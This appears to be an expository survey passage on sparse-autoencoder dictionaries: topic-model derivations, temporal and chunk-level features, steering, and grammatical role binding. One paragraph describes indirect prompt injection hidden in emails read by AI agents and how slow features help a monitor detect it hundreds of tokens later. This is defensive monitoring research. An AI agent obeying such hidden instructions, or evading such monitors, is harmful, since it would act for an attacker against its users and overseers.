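Let each strength come from a Gamma distribution, a standard distribution for positive numbers, with rate β. As the contributions become more numerous and smaller, the total strength of topic *k* approaches a Gamma distribution with shape κθₖ, where κ is the limit of the expected number of contributions times the shape parameter of each one. The total over all topics, *s*, then has a Gamma distribution with shape κ. If κ is large, each topic's share of the total is close to θₖ, so the embedding is approximately:

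x = s W θ + noise

The columns of W are the topic directions. If we write z for sθ, this becomes x = W z + noise, which is the decoder of a sparse autoencoder without its constant vector. Girrbach and Akata then look for the most probable *s* and θ given the embedding. These are the values that minimise:

‖x − W z‖² / 2σ² + βs + (1 − κ) log s + Σ (1 − αₖ) log θₖ

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and the αₖ are the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution. Setting κ and every αₖ to 1 removes the last two terms. The proportions in θ add up to 1, so *s* is just the sum of the feature values, which leaves:

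‖x − W z‖² / 2σ² + β (z₁ + z₂ + … )

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the L1 loss used to train the early dictionaries, with λ = 2σ²β.

The result follows mostly from treating an embedding as a sum of fixed directions, which combines the linear representation hypothesis with the second assumption. The first assumption mainly determines the penalty. When Girrbach and Akata replace that assumption with a rule that exactly *k* topics are present, they get an approximate derivation of TopK. The independence assumption adds little, because sorting a Poisson-distributed number of contributions into topics at random already makes the topic totals independent.

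The last step has a gap, because the topic shares are close to θ only when κ is large, but the L1 penalty appears only when κ is 1. The derivation also doesn't depend on the columns of W being themes. The same loss would follow if they stood for punctuation marks, and autoencoders trained with it on single tokens do learn features for apostrophes. So the derivation shows that an autoencoder *can* be a topic model, but whether its features are themes depends on the vectors it is trained on.

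### From features to topics

An autoencoder has thousands of features and no word lists, while people usually want fifty or a hundred topics they can read. Girrbach and Akata bridge the gap with a procedure called SAE-TM:

1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings, then leave it unchanged.
2. They learn a word distribution for each feature. The model predicts each document's words from a mixture that is 30 percent general word frequency and 70 percent the distributions of the active features, weighted by how strongly each fires. The general part accounts for common words, so the features don't have to.
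3. They represent each feature by the average embedding of its most probable words, group similar features with the k-means clustering algorithm, and average the word distributions in each group.

Changing the number of topics only requires repeating the last step. A dictionary trained once on a huge collection can also be used on a small one. The study of Japanese prints described below uses a general-purpose text dictionary with 49,152 features, learned from 480 million passages of Wikipedia and web text.

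To compare SAE-TM with eight neural topic models, Girrbach and Akata trained a separate dictionary of 3,072 features on each of five text collections: newsgroup posts, film reviews, restaurant reviews, news stories and tweets. To measure coherence, they had a language model pick out a word from another topic that had been added to five of a topic's top words, a task where random guessing would succeed 17 percent of the time. The language model also rated how well each topic's top 20 words belonged together, from 0 to 100. They measured diversity as the average distance between the top words of different topics. The table shows results for SAE-TM and the three strongest competitors, first with 50 topics and then with 500.

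| Model | Intruder found (%) | Coherence rating | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-TM | 54.3 → 40.5 | 77.3 → 71.2 | 3.67 → 3.57 |
| TSCTM | 44.6 → 21.7 | 69.8 → 17.7 | 3.87 → 3.70 |
| CombinedTM | 40.9 → 31.8 | 70.2 → 50.8 | 3.24 → 3.24 |
| AVITM | 38.7 → 31.1 | 69.1 → 59.6 | 3.36 → 3.13 |

On average, SAE-TM's topics were the most coherent at both sizes and the second most diverse. But some competitors' averages include a complete failure on one collection. CombinedTM's average was lowered by the tweets, for which it produced nearly identical topics, but on restaurant reviews its intruder score was slightly higher than SAE-TM's at most sizes. On three image collections, SAE-TM had the most coherent topics, but several competitors had more diverse ones.

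Coherent topics may still not fit the documents they are assigned to. When a language model classified whether topics active in a document were relevant to it, only 38 percent of SAE-TM's topics were rated relevant, compared with 29 percent for the best competitor. Some of the rejected topics were probably too broad for the model to connect with the text, but the low rate is a good reason to read some documents before trusting a topic's name.

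Girrbach and Akata also studied 177,897 Japanese woodblock prints from the 1740s to the present. A language model captioned each print, and the general-purpose text dictionary supplied the features. Domestic scenes were most common between 1780 and 1804 and declined afterwards. Kimonos and other traditional clothing became much rarer in the twentieth century, while landscapes and buildings became more common. These trends are plausible, but they come from captions. If the captioning model describes clothing in more detail in older-style prints, the difference in captions would look like a change in what artists drew.

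### Feeding features into older topic models

An earlier approach keeps LDA but replaces its words with features. In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) used an open Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features with its published labels. For each document, they counted the tokens on which each feature's activation was above the 80th percentile of its usual nonzero values. They used a language model to remove features that looked spurious or only grammatical. They then gave the counts to LDA and two other topic models, which treated them much like word counts.

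LDA with features needs no new dictionary, and it describes topics with feature labels instead of lists of words. On a poem by Phillis Wheatley about being brought from Africa to America, both it and ordinary LDA found a religious topic. Ordinary LDA's other topics were broad poetic themes, while LDA with features found one topic on history and civic life and another on race and cultural identity.

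Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a document and the topics that two models had assigned to it, then asked which set described it better. Across three kinds of topic model, eight collections and two ways of presenting topics, the version with features beat the version with words in 42 of 48 comparisons. Its advantage was largest on short Reddit comments, poems and stories, where it would win about three times in four. A study with 68 human judges gave similar rankings. The main exception to the features' advantage was summaries of US congressional bills, which precise keywords described better than feature labels did.

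Features improved the descriptions of topics and also changed which topics were found, especially on Reddit comments and poems. Almost none of the feature-based topics from those texts varied in prevalence across documents in roughly the same way as a topic from ordinary LDA, compared with more than 70 percent on the bills and on Wikipedia articles. Features seem to add most when a text's subject is hard to tell from its vocabulary.

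Joh and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Top Words*, found that keeping only the features with reliable labels makes the topics worse, although those are the features people can read. They trained dictionaries on document embeddings, ran LDA on the features, and compared the results with categories that people had assigned to the documents. On newsgroup posts, their method had an F1 score of 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the best competitor and 0.37 for LDA on words. On Reuters news stories, LDA on words had a slightly higher overall score.

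The dictionaries that were best at this were not the easiest to label. When Joh and Yu increased the number of features allowed per document from 8 to 32 for one dictionary size, the F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.66, but the share of features with a reliable label fell from 35 to 14 percent. Their solution, MonoTM, uses every feature to work out how much of each topic a document contains, then describes the topics using only features whose labels pass a test. For one topic in the newsgroup posts, the most characteristic words suggested the name "Gun rights", while MonoTM's features suggested "American culture wars", which also covers the posts about sexuality, morality and civil liberties.

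However, a description may leave out something the topic depends on. Joh and Yu checked which strongly associated features the descriptions had excluded. In the Reuters stories, about 71 percent of these features seemed to concern format, register or numbers. In the other two collections, most concerned meaning or broad kinds of discourse, though features with reliable labels usually fired on similar documents.

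### Why token-by-token training favours wording

Unlike dictionaries for document embeddings, dictionaries for chat models normally learn from one token's activation at a time, and many of their features are about wording or format. For example, one published feature fires on "The" at the start of a sentence.

Much of this comes from the loss, which rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing everything in each activation, including which word the token is, its part of speech and whether it follows a line break. These details change from token to token and compete with the subject of the passage for a limited number of active features. The loss also treats every token as a separate example, so it doesn't encourage the autoencoder to use the same feature for the subject throughout a passage.

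Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate what is missing with a sentence about photosynthesis. A feature for plant biology should stay on for the whole sentence, while a feature for plural nouns should fire only on words like "plants". They reserve 20 percent of the dictionary for features of the first kind and add a term to the loss that rewards them for staying similar from one token to the next:

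−log [ exp(sim(hₜ, hₜ₋₁)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(hₜ, hʲₜ₋₁)) ]

Here hₜ contains the values of the reserved features at token *t*, and sim is cosine similarity. The sum covers the previous token from the same text and the corresponding tokens from other texts in the training batch. The term is small when a token resembles the previous token more than it resembles tokens from other texts, so keeping the features on all the time wouldn't make it small. The full loss also includes the same comparison in the other direction.

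In two small language models, probes identified a question's subject better from these temporal dictionaries than from standard ones, and they identified parts of speech as well or nearly as well. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrast with a simple penalty on features changing between tokens, the features carried less information about the subject.

They then compared the preferred and rejected answers in human judgements that Anthropic had collected to train harmless assistants. Features for crime and violence fired more on the rejected answers, as expected, but so did features for formal language and quotations. They found out why by reading the data. Raters often had to choose between a detailed harmful answer and a short irrelevant one, and chose the irrelevant one. A model trained on these judgements could learn that short, unhelpful answers are good.

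### Letting each feature set its own pace

The temporal method requires the researcher to decide in advance how many features should change slowly. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide. Each feature has a running state, h, which the decoder uses in place of the feature's current value, a:

hₜ = λ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) aₜ

In this formula, λ is a number between 0 and 0.999 that the autoencoder learns separately for each feature. While a feature is inactive, its state halves with every token if λ = 0.5, and about every 69 tokens if λ = 0.99. Training produces a high λ for a feature if its past values help to reconstruct later activations.

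Most features were fast, and these tended to respond to local patterns such as letters or parts of words. Luo and colleagues defined the slow features as the 1 percent with the highest λ, which mostly followed subject matter. In a text made by joining exam questions from different subjects, a probe using the slowest features identified the current subject almost as well as a probe using features chosen using subject labels.

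Any running average is good at tracking something that stays the same for a long time, so part of this result might come from the averaging rather than the features. Luo and colleagues tested this by adding running averages to an ordinary dictionary after training it, and report that learning the features and their speeds together worked better.

The slow features were harder to label, with labels that scored 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.89 for fast features. The slow features also fired disproportionately on punctuation and conjunctions, where a model may be gathering information about the preceding text. Someone who looked only at the tokens where a feature fires could easily think it represents commas when it represents a subject.

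Slow features may be useful for monitoring AI agents. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something an agent reads, such as an email, and the agent may not act on it until hundreds of tokens later. Luo and colleagues had Gemma-2-2B read records of another model working as an agent. They used only attacks that had failed, so that the agent's own actions wouldn't reveal the attack. Fast features and ordinary dictionaries were best at detecting an injection at the end of the untrusted text, but their accuracy fell towards chance after that. Slow features kept more of the signal up to 350 tokens later.

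### Learning from whole passages

A more direct remedy is to average activations over a longer stretch of text, as Der and colleagues do for turns of conversation. In *Beyond Token Scale* (September 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues tested averaging on ordinary text and also changed what the autoencoder has to predict.

They used layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, and a billion tokens of text. From each document they took pairs of neighbouring chunks, A and B, each between 32 and 512 tokens long. The model read the two chunks separately, so the activations for A contained nothing from B. The researchers then averaged the activations over each chunk and trained three kinds of dictionary:

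| Dictionary | Input | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-Chunk | Average for A | Average for A |
| Cross-Chunk | Average for A | Average for B, and the reverse |
| Joint-Chunk | Average for A | Average for A using all features, and for B using half of them |

Averaging makes the details of any one word less important, but the autoencoder must still reconstruct whatever wording and formatting remain. Training it to predict the neighbouring chunk reduces this problem further. Two passages from the same article may share few words, so a feature for their common subject helps predict one from the other, while a feature for a particular phrase often doesn't.

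For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a standard token-level dictionary and a temporal one on the same text. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, with about 128 active at a time.

#### How many features are about meaning?

To find out, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary. For each feature, they gave a language model ten passages on which the feature fired strongly, all from different documents, and did not tell it which dictionary the feature came from. A feature counted as semantic if at least six of the passages shared a stable meaning or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern, was enough to explain them.

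In the Mean-Chunk dictionary, 34.8 percent of features passed, compared with 17.2 percent in the standard one. This suggests that only about one in six features in a standard dictionary is semantic. The features that failed were not necessarily about wording, because a feature also failed if its passages had nothing clear in common.

The temporal dictionary did no better than the standard one, at about 17 percent. This is hard to reconcile with Bhalla and colleagues' results, although they instead measured how well probes could identify a subject from many features together. A dictionary can hold that information even if a judge would call few of its features semantic.

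#### Matching passages with few words in common

In the retrieval test, each dictionary had to match a passage to another from the same document, mixed in with 748 passages of the same length from other documents. The matching passages shared at most 10 percent of their combined vocabulary. One pair, about volcanic activity, shared no content words.

Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the temporal dictionary, the better of the two token-level dictionaries. Guessing would succeed less than 1 percent of the time. The task suits Cross-Chunk because recognising what two parts of a document have in common is close to what it was trained to do. A shared style could also help it find the match. But the token-level features must carry a lot of information about subject and style too, because the temporal dictionary's score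 was so close.

#### Detecting backtracking without cue words

The last test concerns features for kinds of reasoning, which in ordinary dictionaries often activate on cue words. The word "wait", for instance, is a cue for backtracking, which means revising a plan after hitting an obstacle. But "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes backtracking without using the word, and "Please wait by the entrance" has nothing to do with backtracking.

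Wang and colleagues had a language model write 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning. They used 400 of each kind to choose the best feature in each dictionary and kept the other 100 for testing. They set each feature's threshold so it fired on at most 5 percent of a sample of ordinary documents. The language model then wrote two new versions of each test passage, one with the reasoning but no cue words and one with cue words but no reasoning.

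Without the cue words, the Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66 percent of the backtracking passages, while the features from both token-level dictionaries detected less than 5 percent.

That gap probably overstates the difference. The test deliberately removed the words on which the two token-level features had fired from the rewrites and kept them in the passages without reasoning. It didn't do the same for the words that most affected the Mean-Chunk feature. Backtracking also seems to be a favourable case. Wang and colleagues gave each dictionary a single score across all five kinds of reasoning, combining how well it detected reasoning without cue words and how well it rejected cue words without reasoning. The standard dictionary scored 46.6 percent, while several versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59 and 64 percent. On the original passages, with their cue words intact, the temporal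 dictionary detected the most reasoning.

Still, the chunk-level features look clearly better for collecting examples of backtracking, because a feature that needs the word "wait" would miss most of the unusual ones.

### Can a theme also be a handle?

Girrbach and Akata conclude more broadly from their derivation that features are themes that together explain an embedding, so a single feature may be poorly suited to controlling a model. This would explain why steering with features worked so badly in AxBench. But the derivation covers only how an autoencoder fits a set of vectors, not how a model's later layers use them, and a direction's effect on the output depends on those layers. Their experiments couldn't test this either, because their features came from embedding models, which don't generate text.

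Some single features clearly steer the model, including the code-error feature and the feature for unknown names. There is evidence that features for themes steer better than features for wording. Bhalla and colleagues tested 30 features and found that their temporal dictionary offered a better trade-off between expressing the concept and staying coherent than standard dictionaries did. Turning up a standard feature too far often made the model repeat the same token, while the high-level features changed what the text was about and worked over a wider range of strengths. This makes sense because steering usually pushes every token in the same direction, and a feature for a theme tends to stay on for a whole passage.

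Wang and colleagues got a similar result with 1,000 features from each dictionary. Mean-Chunk had the highest average steering score, although they used each feature's score at the best of several strengths, which gives every dictionary a higher average than a strength fixed in advance would. In the prompt-injection study, Luo and colleagues asked the monitor whether an attack had occurred and pushed its activations along a direction built from slow features. This shifted its answer more consistently than pushing along directions built from ordinary features.

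Whole topics can also be used to steer a model. Zheng and colleagues added up the directions of a topic's features, weighted by their importance to the topic, and used the sum to steer Gemma 2 as it continued the words "A text about". When they steered with a sports topic at low strength, the model wrote about the history and customs of a place. At three times that strength it wrote about the NBA draft, and at five times about a college basketball player.

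So a feature that represents a theme can still be used to steer a model. But the comparisons by Bhalla and Wang are between dictionaries, and they don't show whether even the best thematic features can steer as well as a prompt.

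## Following one concept through grammatical roles, word forms and languages

"The actor will see the chef" and "The chef will see the actor" use the same words to describe different events. A dictionary could have a single feature for "actor" that fires in both sentences, or separate features for the actor as subject and the actor as object. It could also have a feature for "actor" that fires alongside a general feature for subjects or objects.

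Whether a dictionary has one feature for a concept or a separate one for each grammatical role matters to anyone who builds contrast sets from one kind of sentence. Suppose the actor is the subject in every positive example. If the dictionary has a single "actor" feature, the search will find it, and it will work on other sentences too. If there is a feature for each role, the search will find only the one for subjects, and someone who used it to count mentions of actors would miss those in other roles, as in "The studio hired the actor." The search might also return a feature for subjects in general, if the texts without the concept have fewer nouns in subject position.

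### Several features on one word

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, looked up the word "growing" near the start of *Moby-Dick*, in "Whenever I find myself growing grim". The dictionary was an early one, which Bricken and colleagues trained on a language model with a single layer. Only four features contributed noticeably to the activation:

| What the feature responds to | Strength (% of its maximum) |
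|---|---|
| "Grow" and its other forms | 45 |
| Words that often come before "me", "myself" or "I" | 15 |
| Words ending in "-ing" | 12 |
| Verbs to do with the body | 8 |

One feature identifies the word, another identifies its form, and the other two seem to reflect the role it plays in the text. A search starting from "grew" or "grows" should therefore find the same word feature.

The body feature is the least convincing of the four. Its automatic label mentions physical force, which doesn't fit. Grindrod read its top examples and found verbs used with body parts, as in "his knees flexed". That pattern seems to suit a sentence about growing grim about the mouth, but the feature activates before the model has processed "mouth", so it must be responding to earlier text or reflecting a prediction of what comes next.

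Grindrod calls the example cherry-picked, because most words activate more features, including some that are hard to interpret. He also warns against assuming that the parts used to rebuild an activation are parts of a word's meaning. If you printed every English word and cut the pages into strips, you could rebuild many words from the same strips, but the strips wouldn't mean anything.

A dictionary can also combine a word and its context in one feature. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found separate features for "the" in particular subject areas, such as mathematics.

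### Binding a word to its role

A word feature and a role feature are enough to describe the actor as subject at the token "actor", but not in a vector that represents a whole sentence. This is because the directions for "actor", "chef", "subject" and "object" add up to the same total whichever noun is the subject.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that models solve this problem with filler-role binding, an idea that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed in 1990. Each word is a filler with its own vector *f*, and each role has a vector *r*. The activation is:

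h = W vec( f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … ) + b

*f* ⊗ *r* is the grid of numbers made by multiplying every entry of *f* by every entry of *r*. The grids for all the word-role pairs add up to one grid, which vec writes out as a single list. W and b then turn the list into an activation.

Let "actor" be (2, 1), "chef" (−1, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1), and leave out the verb. With these simple role vectors, the subject's vector ends up in the left column of the grid and the object's vector in the right column:

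| Sentence | Left column | Right column | Sum of the two words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor will see the chef | (2, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| The chef will see the actor | (−1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |

The two sentences have the same sum of word vectors but different grids. Multiplying the grid by (1, 0) returns the left column, which gives the subject. This step is called unbinding, and it also works for less simple role vectors, as long as none is a weighted sum of the others.

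A sparse autoencoder's feature for the actor as subject can do the same thing by unbinding the subject, multiplying the result by the vector for "actor" entry by entry, and adding the products. When the actor sees the chef, the total is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. When the chef sees the actor, it is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1, and ReLU changes this to zero. So a dictionary can have separate features for the actor as subject and the actor as object even if the model builds both from the same vector for "actor".

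Either of these two features may be hard to find by searching near the other. Before W is applied, the cosine similarity of two word-role pairs is the similarity of the words times the similarity of the roles. If the role vectors are perpendicular, the actor as subject and the actor as object have a similarity of zero. Someone searching the neighbours of the actor-as-subject feature might therefore find directors as subjects before the actor as object.

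### The experiment with 159 word-role pairs

Zhang and McCoy tested the formula on sentences of the form "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]". The subject and object came from a list of 77 occupations, and the verb was "see", "help", "visit", "teach" or "call". Every possible combination gives 29,645 sentences, with 159 word-role pairs to look for (77 subjects, 77 objects and 5 verbs).

The study used three embedding models and three language models. It took the sentence vector from each embedding model and the last layer's activation at the full stop from each language model, since by that point the model has processed the whole sentence. The formula explained 90 to 94 percent of the variance in the embedding models and 64 to 74 percent in the language models.

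They also tested more directly whether grammatical roles share a representation of the word. They fitted the formula again for the embedding models, this time leaving out sentences with any of seven nouns as the subject or any of seven others as the object. For example, the training sentences included "professor" as an object but never as a subject. On sentences with these missing combinations, the formula still explained 95 percent of the variance, compared with 97 percent on ordinary test sentences. It could only do this by combining information from sentences with "professor" as an object and sentences with other subjects. This is good evidence that the two roles share a representation of the word, at least in embedding models and simple sentences.

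Zhang and McCoy then compared three kinds of dictionary. The unsupervised ones used TopK. The supervised ones had 159 features, and training pushed each feature towards a particular word-role pair. The constructed ones also had a feature for each pair, but Zhang and McCoy calculated the weights from the fitted formula. The table shows the features' average quality as a percentage.

| Model | Unsupervised | Supervised | Constructed |
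|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (embedding) | 72.5 | 99.99 | 99.8 |
| EmbeddingGemma (embedding) | 92.6 | 97.3 | 99.98 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (embedding) | 80.8 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3-8B (language) | 94.1 | 99.8 | 94.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B (language) | 94.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (language) | 97.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 |

A feature's quality is its AUC for distinguishing sentences that contain its word-role pair from sentences that don't, so guessing would score 50 percent. Zhang and McCoy compared each unsupervised feature with all 159 pairs on the training sentences, assigned it the pair it matched best, and scored it again on test sentences.

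The high scores in the unsupervised column don't show that dictionaries learn a separate feature for each role, because "actor in any role" was not among the concepts a feature could match. Suppose a feature fires equally strongly whenever a sentence mentions an actor, whatever the actor's role. Among the sentences where the actor isn't the subject, one in 77 has the actor as object. The feature ties those with the sentences where the actor is the subject, which counts as half a success, and ranks all the others correctly. Its quality as a feature for the actor as subject would be 1 − ½ × 1/77, or about 99.4 percent, which is higher than any average in the unsupervised column.

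Comparing only the sentences where the actor is the subject with those where the actor is the object would show whether a feature depends on the actor's grammatical role. A feature that does not depend on it would score 50 percent.

High quality doesn't guarantee few false finds either, because each occupation is the subject of only one sentence in 77. If 2 percent of the other sentences activate a feature more strongly than a typical correct sentence does, there will be about three false finds for every two true ones. The scores are averages over features, so they don't show how many of the 159 pairs have a good feature.

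The template also limits the result. Because the subject always comes first, a feature for the subject looks the same as a feature for the first noun. The dictionaries were also trained only on these sentences, which differ in just three words. A general-purpose dictionary has to cover much more and may not have enough features for every word in every role.

A small experiment on GPT-2 has a similar ambiguity. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) used prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". At the last token, some features fired far more strongly when a particular name was the indirect object than when it was the subject. But the indirect object is also the next word in all these prompts, so a feature that seems to represent "Mary as indirect object" may only indicate that the model is about to write "Mary".

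These features weren't essential to the answer. When Munigety removed fifteen of them at once, the model still chose the right name 98 percent of the time. With reworded prompts or new names, removing them had much less effect, even when the features fired as before.

### Plural nouns, plural subjects and plural verbs

Grammatical number is easier to study, because the form of an English verb shows which noun the model treats as the subject. After "The men in the park", the next verb should be "are" rather than "is", although the singular noun "park" is closer to the verb. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) traced how Pythia-70m, a small six-layer language model, selects the verb form.

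They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and looked for features whose values hardly overlapped between the two versions. They then swapped a feature's value between the sentences in each pair and measured the effect on the model's preference for singular or plural forms of 367 verbs:

strength = (score after the swap − original score) / (other sentence's score − original score)

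Suppose the singular sentence scores 2 and the plural one scores −1, where higher scores favour singular verbs. If giving the plural sentence the feature's singular value raises its score to 0.5, the score has risen by 1.5 of the 3 points between the two sentences, so the strength is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5.

The search found several features for plural nouns. One fires most on words for people, such as traders, women and soldiers, another on words for objects, such as lamps and trucks, and a third on words related to art and religion. This resembles feature splitting. A search that used only sentences about people could miss the feature for objects.

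Other features depend on the noun's role. One fires when the main subject is plural and stays on through the words that follow. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should be singular to agree with "minister", but this feature pushes the model towards a plural verb. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature, the model's preference for a singular verb increased.

Labelling a feature with a grammatical role requires both steering it and checking its values without steering. Steering alone would have mislabelled another feature that Solinsky and Pakhomov studied. Turning it up at the end of phrases like "The dogs that the woman sees" strongly favoured plural verbs, as a feature for plural main subjects should. But without steering, its values followed the noun inside the clause ("woman"), not the main subject ("dogs").

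A faster gradient-based search, similar to the attribution method for finding candidate features, missed some important features. It worked worse on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, so for those models the researchers tested every feature in the dictionaries for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors.

#### Is singular the default?

Nearly all the noun features Solinsky and Pakhomov found had high activations for plural nouns and low activations for singular ones. In Pythia, they found features for singular nouns in only one of four sets of sentences. The embedding dictionaries for the two larger models contained one such feature in total. They conclude that the models mark a noun as plural and treat the absence of a mark as singular. Linguists describe number in many human languages in a similar way.

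If this is right, removing a plural mark should be enough to make a noun singular, but adding one feature might not make it fully plural. The table shows the strength of the leading feature in each model's embedding layer for sentences like "The man that the dog bites".

| Model | Plural made singular | Singular made plural |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.56 | 0.26 |
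| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.69 |

Pythia and Gemma fit the prediction, but Llama doesn't. In Pythia, the eight features found for these sentences have strengths that add up to 3.6 for making plurals singular, so their effects must overlap and the strengths can't be separate shares of the total effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders sometimes split what should have been one feature into several.

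The dictionary may cause part of the asymmetry. A sparse autoencoder is trained to use few features, and if singular nouns are more common, it can use fewer by treating singular as the default and adding a feature only for plurals. This could happen even if the model represented singular and plural symmetrically. A useful check would be to compare the model's average activations on singular and plural nouns without a dictionary.

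The default also applies only to nouns. The model does have a feature that favours singular verbs. This feature is usually active when the next word should be a verb, and plural subjects suppress it.

### Grammatical features shared across languages

One of the verb features in Pythia promotes the plural verb forms "are" and "have" in English, "sont" in French, "são" in Portuguese and "hanno" in Italian. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such shared features across 23 languages. They studied Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for many languages.

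The researchers trained a probe on the middle layer's activations for each grammatical concept, such as tense, gender or number, in each language. They then used attribution to find the 32 features with the most influence on each probe, and compared the lists across languages. The overlap, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was as high as 50 percent for some concepts. At 50 percent, two lists of 32 share about 21 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

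Different concepts shared fewer features, overlapping by 14 percent on average. Masculine gender and singular number overlapped by 41 percent, which makes sense because many languages express both with the same ending or pronoun. A feature found with masculine singular examples could therefore belong to either concept.

Brinkmann and colleagues then removed every feature that was on the lists for at least two languages. The probes' average accuracy in Llama fell to 61 percent, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64 percent, so that quarter accounted for most of the effect. The probes therefore depended on shared features, but a probe can use information that the model itself does not use.

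To test the model's own behaviour, they had Llama translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they turned one feature up or down. Changing a single feature often turned a present-tense sentence into a past-tense one, or a singular into a plural, and rarely changed the other grammatical concepts they measured. For some concepts, one feature was not enough. They had to adjust the strength for each concept and language, often beyond its natural range, and some translations became nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on what the model wrote.

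Grammatical features can carry over to other languages, but researchers have to check each one. Among concept features, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on descriptions of the bridge in several languages, while the "living room" feature mostly fails on French. Which features are useful can also depend on the purpose of the search. A topic label should usually apply in every language, but someone studying why a model replies in the wrong language needs the features that differ between languages.

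### Parts of speech in artificial languages

Researchers can check grammatical features against the rules of an artificial language because those rules are known. In the tiny models that Menon and colleagues trained on a simple fragment of English, TopK dictionaries contained a feature for each part of speech. Training dictionaries with the L1 penalty on the same models consistently failed to produce interpretable features.

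The scaling of the autoencoder's inputs and outputs also made a large difference. When TopK reconstructions replaced the model's activations, the share of generated sentences that were grammatical ranged from 92 percent to less than 1 percent, depending on the scaling. The original model's share was more than 99 percent, so someone searching with a bad dictionary could easily have concluded that the model had learned less grammar than it had.

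*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation for such differences. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can isolate nouns only if such a boundary separates them from everything else. TopK can draw more flexible boundaries, but it uses the same number of features for every token, which works poorly if some concepts need more dimensions than others. On a similar grammar with subjects, verbs and objects, most of the autoencoders tested in the paper had features that fired on more than one part of speech.

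Menon and colleagues found that changing the features for other parts of speech, like changing the adjective feature, had no visible effect on what the model wrote.

### A crossed test

A reader with an open model and a dictionary can test whether a word keeps its feature across roles by putting several words in several roles and recording which features fire. In simple sentences, the subject usually comes first and does the action, so the test needs sentences that separate these properties:

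| Sentence | Role of "actor" | Does the actor do the seeing? | Does "actor" come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor will see the chef. | Subject | Yes | Yes |
| The chef will see the actor. | Object | No | No |
| The actor will be seen by the chef. | Subject | No | Yes |
| The chef will be seen by the actor. | After "by" | Yes | No |
| It is the actor that the chef will see. | Object of "see", moved forward | No | Yes |

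1. Choose 20 nouns that are each a single token for the model. Put each noun in all five kinds of sentence, with five different partners and four verbs. This makes 2,000 sentences.
2. Run the model and save every feature's value at the noun and at the full stop.
3. Average each feature's values for each noun in each kind of sentence.

Features need to be examined at both the noun and the full stop. At the word "actor", no feature can distinguish "The actor will see" from "The actor will be seen", because the sentences differ only after that word. At the full stop the model has processed the whole sentence, but every sentence has a subject, so a general feature for subjects would fire on all of them. General role features are therefore easier to find at the noun, while features for a particular word in a particular role are easier to find at the full stop.

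The table below shows invented values for four features, using only two nouns and two roles. The right-hand column is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of the role depends on the word:

interaction = (actor as subject − actor as object) − (chef as subject − chef as object)

| Feature | Actor, subject | Actor, object | Chef, subject | Chef, object | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
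| Word | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Role | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Word in role | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Word, stronger in one role | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If "actor" has a word feature, examples with the actor in one role are enough to find it. If "actor" has only word-in-role features, finding them all requires examples of every role, and a count of sentences that mention actors should include any sentence where at least one of these features fires. The feature in the bottom row would detect actors in both roles, but a threshold between 2 and 6 would exclude the actor as object.

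An interaction doesn't prove that the model binds words to roles. Suppose that, at the noun, "actor" adds 4 to a feature's score, being a subject adds 4, and the encoder's constant subtracts 6. The feature has a value of 2 when "actor" is the subject and zero otherwise, so it seems to represent that word in that role. But the model only added two separate signals, and the autoencoder's threshold created the interaction.

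With thousands of features to choose from, some will fit one of these patterns by chance. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, point out that the right control depends on the claim. A grammatical feature should still activate when the words change, while a feature for a word doesn't have to. So it makes sense to choose role features using ten of the nouns and test them on the other ten. Word features need to be tested on kinds of sentence not used to choose them.

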